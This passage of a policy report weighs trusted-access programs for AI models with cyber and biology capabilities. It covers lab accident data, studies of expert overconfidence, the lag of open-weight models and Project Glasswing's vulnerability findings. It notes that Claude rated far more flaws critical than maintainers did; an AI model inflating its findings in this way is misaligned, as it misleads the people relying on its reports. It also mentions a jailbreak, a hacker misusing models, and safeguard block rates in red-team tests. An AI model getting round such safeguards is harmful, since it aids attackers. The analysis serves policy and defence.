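The European Commission is considering whether the incidents broke the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to reduce the risks from their models (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, Euronews, October 2026). It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organization in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027 and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies.

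The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these tests. Stanciuc gives the argument that it does, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act would not cover some of the work in which developers deliberately switch safeguards off. By contrast, US select-agent rules require every organization they regulate, including the many that do research, to report a release immediately.

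The trusted-access programs have little like this duty. The 24-hour notice in OpenAI's biology terms covers suspected misuse and unauthorized access, which may not include an honest mistake by an authorized user. A developer that never hears about such mistakes can't calculate an accident rate or warn other customers about a procedure that doesn't work.

### Whether training and restriction prevent accidents

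Supporters of vetting can reasonably reply that untrained people would have more accidents, but direct evidence is hard to find. According to the Canadian study of affected persons, earlier research paid little or no attention to who has accidents, and no study cited here compares accident rates between trained and untrained staff doing the same work.

In the United States in 2024, 41 registered organizations gave medical follow-up to 69 people after releases, or 1.7 people per organization. The 190 unregistered organizations gave it to 876 people, or 4.6 per organization. Staff in a clinical laboratory may handle a sample on an open bench before they know what it contains, so more of them come into contact with it. The figures suggest that accidents affect fewer people where staff are prepared for the pathogen. They don't show whether accidents are also rarer there, because nobody reports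 how many people work in the unregistered laboratories.

Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, analyzed 1,126 incidents, of which 81 involved deaths and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. Among these incidents, higher containment was associated with lower odds of death or an outbreak. Failure to kill a pathogen fully, as in Beijing, and leaks in wastewater or air, as in Lanzhou, were associated with higher odds. Microbiologists and technicians appeared more often in fatal incidents, while clinicians, researchers and students appeared more often in outbreaks. Because the study includes only accidents, it can't show which of these groups has the fewest.

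Experienced laboratory staff still have accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infected people, most of whom were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. That may only reflect who works in Canadian laboratories. If nine-tenths of the staff are experienced, they could have most of the accidents and still have a lower accident rate than their inexperienced colleagues.

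The stronger part of the reply is that restriction limits the number of places where an accident can happen, whether or not it selects careful people. The United States had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2008. If that many organizations worked with select agents and had releases at the 2024 rate, there would be about 490 releases a year instead of 83. Less experienced organizations might well have a higher rate.

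For AI, this favors vetted access over open release, but it also counts against exempting vetted users from filters that apply to everyone else. Nobody has measured how often vetted AI users have accidents. If they had them as often as approved laboratory workers needed medical follow-up, about 8 per 1,000 each year, a program with 10,000 users would have about 80 accidents a year. In the earlier example, ill-intentioned people in a program of that size accounted for one unit of harm. Accidents would add as much if each caused an average of one-eightieth of a unit. Most would probably cause no harm, like the 2024 releases, so the average would depend almost entirely on how often a vetted user had an accident as bad as the one in Lanzhou.

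## How well experts judge their own risks

The staff who shipped live anthrax from Dugway mostly followed their procedures but overestimated how well those procedures worked. Trusted-access programs depend on similar judgments. Vetted users decide whether a test or experiment is safe to run, and expert advisers help the developer decide what is safe to release. Either group can underestimate a danger despite good intentions.

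### Calibration

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a security tester makes 100 statements, such as "this tool will stay inside the client's network", and is 90% confident in each. If the tester is well calibrated, about 90 of the statements will be true. If only 70 are true, the tester is overconfident, and a client who relied on that confidence will have prepared for 10 mistakes instead of 30.

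To score calibration, researchers group statements by stated probability. If *n* of *N* statements had a stated probability of *f*, and a share *o* of those *n* came true, the group adds *n*(*f* − *o*)²/*N* to the error score, which is zero for perfect calibration. The tester's statements form a single group, so their score is (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04.

Perfect calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful expert also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, a quality researchers call resolution.

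### What studies of experts have found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing predictions by experts in fields such as political science and economics. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in the interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

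The experts were also often wrong when they were nearly certain. A review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, reports on 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. The first figure matters more for safety, because people seldom prepare for something they have ruled out.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) accept that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, but they say many readers exaggerated in concluding that the experts were no better than a chimp throwing darts. They also scored some forecasts made 25 years earlier and found that specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes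 to borders.

Physicists have better data than political experts, but they have been overconfident too. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked the error ranges physicists had published with their measurements. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the range missed, though it should have missed only 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share of misses ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

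The most consistent finding in *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research from several disciplines, is that experts give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate quantities. The review's other results are mixed, and experts often rank themselves too low compared with their peers. Novices also give ranges that are too narrow. In experiments described in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), experts' ranges were closer to the truth than novices' but also narrower, so both groups' ranges missed the true value equally often. Both groups had wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident. A developer reviewing a specialist's application could make the same mistake.

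Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning's 2015 experiments are often cited as showing that experts claim knowledge they cannot have. The Association for Psychological Science describes them in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. A hundred people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 terms, three of which the researchers had invented. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they found invented terms such as "annualized credit". Other participants responded similarly to invented biology terms, even after being warned that some were fake.

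But these people only considered themselves experts. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their studies in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* and found that people who really knew more about a subject were somewhat less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms. This is a reason for trusted-access programs to test what applicants know instead of asking how expert they are, and another reason why Anthropic's preference for evidence it can check is sensible.

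Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the nonexperts were in theirs. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* adds that experts may be less overconfident because they get more answers right. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which answers need checking.

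### Feedback, and why rare disasters give so little

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. The US weather service had included a chance of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. A forecaster who says "30%" finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year has hundreds of forecasts to compare with the results.

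Tetlock's experts had much less chance to learn. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) point out in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that these experts lacked prompt, clear feedback, practice, and rewards for accuracy. They studied a three-year tournament that provided more of these, in which 2,860 people made almost 500,000 forecasts about world events. On average, the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, so good calibration is possible even for complicated political events.

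The risk of disaster is harder to judge because disasters are rare. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA had officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches, according to Perlmutter (2024). The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the true risk was one in 100. The 24 flights were therefore little help in telling which estimate was right, although the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

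A vetted user faces a similar problem. Someone who has run 24 attack tests without damaging anything may be careful or may have been lucky. The risk also grows with repetition, which people tend to underestimate, as Tetlock and colleagues note. If each job has an independent chance *f* of causing serious damage, the chance of at least one such accident in *T* jobs is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵀ*

A tester who accepts a one-in-500 risk of serious damage on each job and does 250 jobs a year has a 39% chance of causing such damage at least once that year, even though each decision might look reasonable when the tester makes it.

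### What specialists predicted about AI and epidemics

The most relevant evidence on advisers comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Participants then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI. The two groups gave similar answers. The specialists' median estimates were as follows.

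| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty for DNA companies to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the scenario also required developers to keep the files of their most advanced models private. The specialists expected these measures to remove about 90% of the risk AI had added. The package did not include exemptions for vetted users, so the estimate is for strict filters and screening combined. It doesn't measure how much of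 the benefit would remain if some biologists used an unfiltered model.

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The generalists, whom the institute had chosen for their success in forecasting tournaments, made the same mistake. Models had probably also met another of the study's thresholds, for long written answers about biological threats.

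A specialist who gave the median answers to these questions believed that the annual risk was 0.3%, that it would be 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, and that AI was years from passing it. Since AI had already passed, the specialist should either have raised the estimate fivefold or decided that the test was a poor measure of danger. In Active Site's later trial, models of that generation did not help novices complete the core laboratory tasks, which gives the second response some support. The increase to 1.5% may also have partly reflected a belief that if AI passed the test early, it would soon be able to do much more.

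This error was about the speed of AI progress, which many other people also underestimated, so it doesn't show that the epidemic estimates were too low. Participants could learn the answer about AI progress within months, but nobody will know soon whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. It would take roughly 250 years without one to favor the lower estimate by 20 to one.

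*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an estimate of similar size by a different method. It covers epidemics started deliberately by a lone attacker and assumes that AI helps with planning and enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza. Under these assumptions, the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an average of 12,000 deaths a year. Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar figures, all with high uncertainty. Their agreement is less reassuring because there have been too few such attacks for anyone to have a record of predicting them.

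Multiplying several expert guesses makes overconfidence worse. Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons, for instance, multiplies three ranges for each group that might build one. If an adviser is 90% sure of each of three such ranges, and the errors are independent, all three should contain the truth 73% of the time. If the ranges are too narrow and each contains the truth only 70% of the time, all three will do so only 34% of the time.

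### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Vetted users also have to judge how much a model helps them, and people can be wrong about this even in work they do every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each one.

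The table compares predictions with results from this trial and a later one. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
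| Measured, late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Measured, late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They misjudged only the effect of the new AI tool, and finishing the tasks hardly changed their minds. They knew how long each task took but had no way to know how long it would have taken without AI. Outside experts did even worse, although the researchers had described the study to them in detail and offered to pay them for accuracy.

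The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models make programmers materially faster. The second trial probably understates the gain, because many people found AI so useful that they refused to work without it. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and that some people declined to take part.

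Self-assessment may still be unreliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Seven people claimed in at least two answers that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

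A developer that asks biologists how much its model would help with dangerous work is therefore relying on a judgment people find hard to make. The programmers overestimated AI's help, but another group could just as easily underestimate it, as the specialists did when they predicted the results of the virology test. Controlled trials like Active Site's are slower and more expensive than asking experts, but they measure directly how much AI helps.

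### From overconfidence to unsafe conduct

People can greatly overestimate a tool and still use it safely. In METR's study, programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Other programmers usually reviewed the finished work, and Becker and colleagues say that code accepted into these projects rarely contains mistakes. The programmers lost time by misjudging the AI, but their misjudgment probably did little damage to the software.

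Overconfidence seems to encourage risk-taking in other settings. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites research linking it to risk-taking in general, and to investors trading too much and making riskier investments. But none of the overconfidence studies described here measured whether overconfident experts broke safety rules, so they can't show that overconfidence leads biologists or security testers to do so.

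In a survey of about 2,400 scientists that *Nature* reported in 2013, 86% said their laboratories were safe places to work, but nearly half had been injured at work. These results suggest that an accident doesn't necessarily make scientists think their workplace is unsafe. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since an animal bite counts as an injury, and the respondents may not be typical.

In a 1990s study, doctors in a children's intensive-care unit estimated that they washed their hands before 73% of contacts with patients, but observers found that they did so before about 9%. The doctors knew the rule and the reason for it. A developer that relies on a customer's own account of its security practices might be misled just as badly, even if the customer is sincere.

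Security experts report better habits than other people. When Google researchers surveyed 231 experts in 2015, 73% said they used a password manager for some of their accounts, compared with 24% of nonexperts. This supports the case for admitting trained users, but the survey relied on self-reports. A password manager also makes the user's own life easier, whereas many safety rules slow people down. Overconfidence probably matters most for those rules, because people who feel sure of the outcome see little reason to accept the delay.

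### Training, review and reporting

In the forecasting tournament, about an hour of training improved calibration, halving overconfidence over the following year. Moore and colleagues taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters who also worked in teams were overconfident by only about one percentage point. But they were predicting events with clear outcomes, and nobody has shown that the benefit extends to estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

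Feedback can also backfire. Newswise's *Expertise as a Liability?* (2022) reports a Rutgers study in which experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions after being told they were wrong. According to Rutgers University, the effect shrank if the experts first wrote a short paragraph about values that mattered to them. A developer that wants advisers to learn from their mistakes may need to correct them without threatening their reputation.

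Developers and advisers could start by writing their predictions down as numbers. Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology) that nobody can tell how good experts' judgments are unless the experts state their confidence and someone compares it with what happened. Advisers could predict when a model will pass a certain test, or how many hours a hired team will need to get past a safeguard, and they would have results within months. A good record on those questions wouldn't prove that they can estimate the risk of an epidemic, but a bad one would be a reason to widen the ranges in their estimates.

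Outside review works best when the reviewers measure something. In METR's trial, the outside experts had no stake in the programmers' habits, but their predictions were less accurate than the programmers' own. A randomized comparison showed that both groups were wrong, just as another laboratory's test exposed the error at Dugway. A panel that only reads a developer's risk report may share the assumptions behind it, and would have had trouble correcting Anthropic's February rating, which omitted the contractors' route to unfiltered models.

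Checklists have a good but uneven record. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues reported on 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where such checklists had become compulsory. Deaths there fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be due to chance. The first hospitals had trained their teams and wanted the project to work, while some of the Ontario hospitals may just have filled in the form. A trusted-access program that only asks customers to attest to a checklist will probably get results more like Ontario's.

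A second person's approval helps only if that person checks independently. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous medicine, but reviewers have found too little good evidence to say whether this reduces errors. Researchers who watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital found that the second nurse almost always knew the first one's answer before checking. The advance approval that Anthropic requires for in-house red-team tests should catch more mistakes if the approver works out the permitted targets before seeing the tester's plan.

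Reports of smaller incidents can supply some of the feedback that disasters are too rare to provide. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed on Challenger, so NASA had warnings about this part long before it lost a crew. American pilots can report errors and near misses confidentially to a program that NASA has run since 1976, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The program has produced many warnings, although nobody can isolate its effect on crashes.

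Voluntary reports miss many incidents. US government inspectors found in 2012 that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the cases in which care harmed Medicare patients, partly because staff did not realize that the events counted as harm. People who misjudge a risk are also likely to misjudge whether an incident is worth reporting. This is a reason for trusted-access programs to set specific reporting triggers rather than ask customers to report anything serious. For example, a program could require a customer to report every time an agent contacts a system outside the approved list, even if no one thinks it did damage. The developer could then compare those reports with its own logs to see how many incidents the customer had missed.

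## How long restriction keeps a capability scarce, and what it costs defenders

Restricting a capability reduces risk only while attackers lack an equally good substitute. Until attackers get one, defenders can use their lead to repair their systems, but those without access have to wait.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most likely substitute for a restricted model is an open-weight one, because an attacker can run it privately and remove its safeguards. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had models attack simulated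 company networks. On one of these, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

The research group Epoch AI published its own cybersecurity estimate in October, listed in its *Open-weight models*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares general ability instead, using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

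| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity than in general, and it also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so public benchmarks may understate how far behind attackers are. The gap also changes quickly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores, it was almost ten months at the end of 2024 and has since been as short as two.

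On June 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* forecast that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark has just passed. One comparable model already existed when Anthropic made the forecast. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, according to CX Today. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, and OpenAI also vets people before lowering its safeguards, so attackers gained much less from it than they would have from an open release.

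It is less clear whether an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview or only the weaker models before it. AISI had warned in July that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so past lags may not predict how long open models will take to catch up.

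Some people argued in April that attackers already had a substitute for Mythos Preview. Researchers at the security company AISLE tested whether smaller models could spot the kind of bugs Mythos Preview had found, but they gave the models only the pieces of code they already knew contained the bugs (Fortune, 2026). Searching a whole program is much harder, although experts told Fortune that someone could build a system to feed a small model one piece at a time.

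### What attackers were using by November

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

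If many attackers had a model as good as Mythos, some of these attacks would probably have been novel. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the most advanced capability was still scarce. It also suggests that withholding the best models does little to prevent the most common attacks, which weaker models have already made easy.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker with modest skills who used two weaker, closed models from late 2025 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests as breaking their rules. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model running on a local computer, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

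This argument is strong for ordinary hacking, where attackers no longer need the best models. It is weaker for finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, and Uren accepts that open-weight models could not yet run a fully automated campaign. Restriction can also be worthwhile even if it will certainly fail eventually, as long as defenders use the time before then.

### What Project Glasswing found

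Project Glasswing is the best test of how defenders use the time that restriction gives them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

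The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' total comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and the partners who answered may differ from those who didn't.

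Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is patched. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the largest part of Glasswing's benefit is unmeasured. Mozilla's results are encouraging, though. According to CyberScoop, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found with Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in a previous version.

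### How much of it got fixed

Outsiders can follow repairs only in open-source software, where Anthropic publishes a record of its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used this record to argue that the project was failing. On November 2, the record contained 37,966 findings, only 217 marked as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked just 15 more as fixed.

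Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article on a German AI news site, checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had undercounted repairs. Software maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws, including some whose maintainers had never replied to Anthropic. The dashboard had shown 421 such fixes in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. So maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws in two months, not 15, but that is still only one repair for every 57 new findings.

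The delays begin before a report reaches a maintainer. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the findings, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws, or one in 60 of all those found. The fix rate for reported flaws was lower in May, at 97 of 1,596, or about one in 16, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

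Some of the reports may not have been worth a maintainer's time. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it is a duplicate or maintainers decline to fix it. Claude also overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. If the partners' ratings were inflated to the same degree, the number of serious flaws would fall from 33,000 to about 18,500.

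The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reportedly rejected 19 of 34 later reports as not being vulnerabilities. Cornelißen could not confirm that count, which comes from a LinkedIn post. But the maintainers changed their rules in October because they were getting too many reports from all sources, and they now accept less serious ones only in public. Defenders can also lose time to false reports that they could have spent repairing real flaws.

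VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, one reason it calls the findings underwhelming. But attackers exploit few flaws of any kind. In the first half of 2026 they exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, which Todd describes as roughly the usual rate. At that rate, the 629 open-source repairs would have prevented the exploitation of about eight flaws. The benefit could be larger if better AI lets attackers exploit flaws that used to be too much trouble. A single flaw in software that millions of people run can also do enormous damage.

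In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", because it is now easier to find flaws than to verify and fix them. It launched a program to provide engineers to critical infrastructure operators and free scans to open-source projects. The scans may add to the backlog of flaws to verify and fix, since nearly 5,000 reports went to maintainers without a human check, at their request.

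### When a patch helps an attacker

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can try to exploit it before users receive the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had shipped them to users. The model did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so vetting at Anthropic or OpenAI cannot stop attackers from using it this way.

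A software fix protects people only once they install it. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital's old scanner may go unpatched for years because its manufacturer no longer updates the software. If defenders publish many fixes at once and users install them slowly, attackers with an open-weight model could be better off for a while.

### The June order

The US government used up part of the defenders' lead. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026 and offered its existing Mythos Preview partners an upgrade to Mythos 5. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that the government forced Anthropic to take both models down on June 12. Anthropic disputed the order, saying that the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow and did not work on most requests. The government first let selected organizations use Mythos again, as Moon reported, and Anthropic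 restored access to both models on June 30.

The suspension lasted 18 days, or 8–10% of a lead of six or seven months. That figure overstates the loss for organizations that kept Mythos Preview or could use OpenAI's models. But the loss was real for those that had planned their work around Mythos 5, and the security leaders who signed the open letter had complained about it.

Taking down Fable 5 could have been reasonable if the jailbreak gave the public much of what Anthropic meant to withhold. This reasoning doesn't apply to vetted users of Mythos 5, who didn't need a jailbreak because they already had permission to use the model with fewer safeguards. Hersman blames the lack of a standard process, which left the government and the company to improvise the rules.

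### Who had to wait

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had about 200 partners at the time, or at most one for every 1,000 that would need the tools. Small operators, such as municipal utilities and regional hospitals, could apply for the Mythos models from October 6, when the merged program opened. That was six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and open-weight models take about that long to catch up. Attackers may therefore have got a comparable model at about the same time as many of these defenders.

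Anthropic replied in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later, but with deliberately cautious filters. It also chose partners whose software many people depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users in every country can install the patch without applying for access. Organizations that write their own software or buy it from a small local supplier lose the most from a narrow program.

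A bank's access to restricted models can depend on its size and country. Large American banks used Mythos Preview and passed their findings on to smaller banks that didn't have it, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings within the program, but later let them share these with regulators, industry groups and the public. Some British banks lacked access to Mythos but could use a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had adapted for security work. A second developer's program can therefore reduce the disadvantage of being left out of the first.

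People without credentials have fewer options. An individual researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but needs a record of reported vulnerabilities. A student or career changer without that record must first find flaws using a public model, and Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce how often those models mistakenly block people trying to write secure code. When Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model handles it, so the user may still get an answer, though a weaker one. An Anthropic manager told Axios at the launch that this would affect some legitimate security work.

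Safeguards also block some approved users. Anthropic tested its safeguards on 50 attempts at complex simulated attacks. The public version of Opus 5.5 blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and the Defense version blocked 46. The Red Team version blocked none and completed 34, as many as the model completed without safeguards. The blocks were not mistakes, since these were attacks, but a small utility with Defense Access would run into the same blocks if it tried a realistic attack on its own network. It would then have to meet the stricter Red Team requirements or hire a firm that does.

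In biology, Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's blocks in August, but nobody has published an estimate of how much research they had delayed.

### What six months is worth in cybersecurity

The earlier example can show what a temporary lead is worth if its figures stand for harm per year. Suppose that attackers get a full substitute after *L* years, and that repairs made before then prevent a share *r* of the harm they would otherwise have done. Total harm in the first year is then

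*L* × (harm under restriction) + (1 − *L*) × (1 − *r*) × 101

Restriction gives 5.05 units a year if the filters apply to everyone and 6.05 if vetted users are exempt. Releasing the model to everyone at the start gives 101.

| Policy | Substitute after 3 months | Substitute after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for everyone, no repairs | 77.0 | 53.0 |
| Vetted users exempt, no repairs | 77.3 | 53.5 |
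| Vetted users exempt, repairs prevent 10% of later harm | 69.7 | 48.5 |
| Vetted users exempt, repairs prevent half of later harm | 39.4 | 28.3 |

With a six-month lead, exempting vetted users adds half a unit of harm, so they need to prevent only 1% of the later harm to offset it. If one vetted user in 10,000 is ill-intentioned, vetted users would have to prevent nearly half of the later harm. The exemptions are therefore easy to justify unless vetted users are much less trustworthy than developers assume.

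How much harm the repairs prevent depends mostly on how quickly people install them. Suppose browser users patch half their remaining flaws every three months. After six months they would have patched 75%, or 60% if defenders spent the first two months waiting for access. If operators of industrial equipment take three years to patch half of theirs, they would have patched only 11% after six months. A six-month lead therefore helps browser users much more than it helps a power company, even if the model finds every flaw in both systems on the first day.

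New software will contain new flaws, so attackers will still have some to find after the current ones are repaired. But defenders can also run the best models on their code before releasing it, and many Glasswing partners already do. That advantage would last beyond the original lead if defenders always got new models some months before attackers did.

### What six months is worth in biology

Defenses against a new disease take much longer to deploy than a software update. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine in December, nearly 11 months later. That was by far the fastest vaccine development in history, and manufacturing and distributing enough for the world took much longer. An international coalition of governments and foundations now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days, but the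 100 days start only after someone has identified the disease. Cleaner indoor air could protect against many diseases, but it requires changes to millions of buildings.

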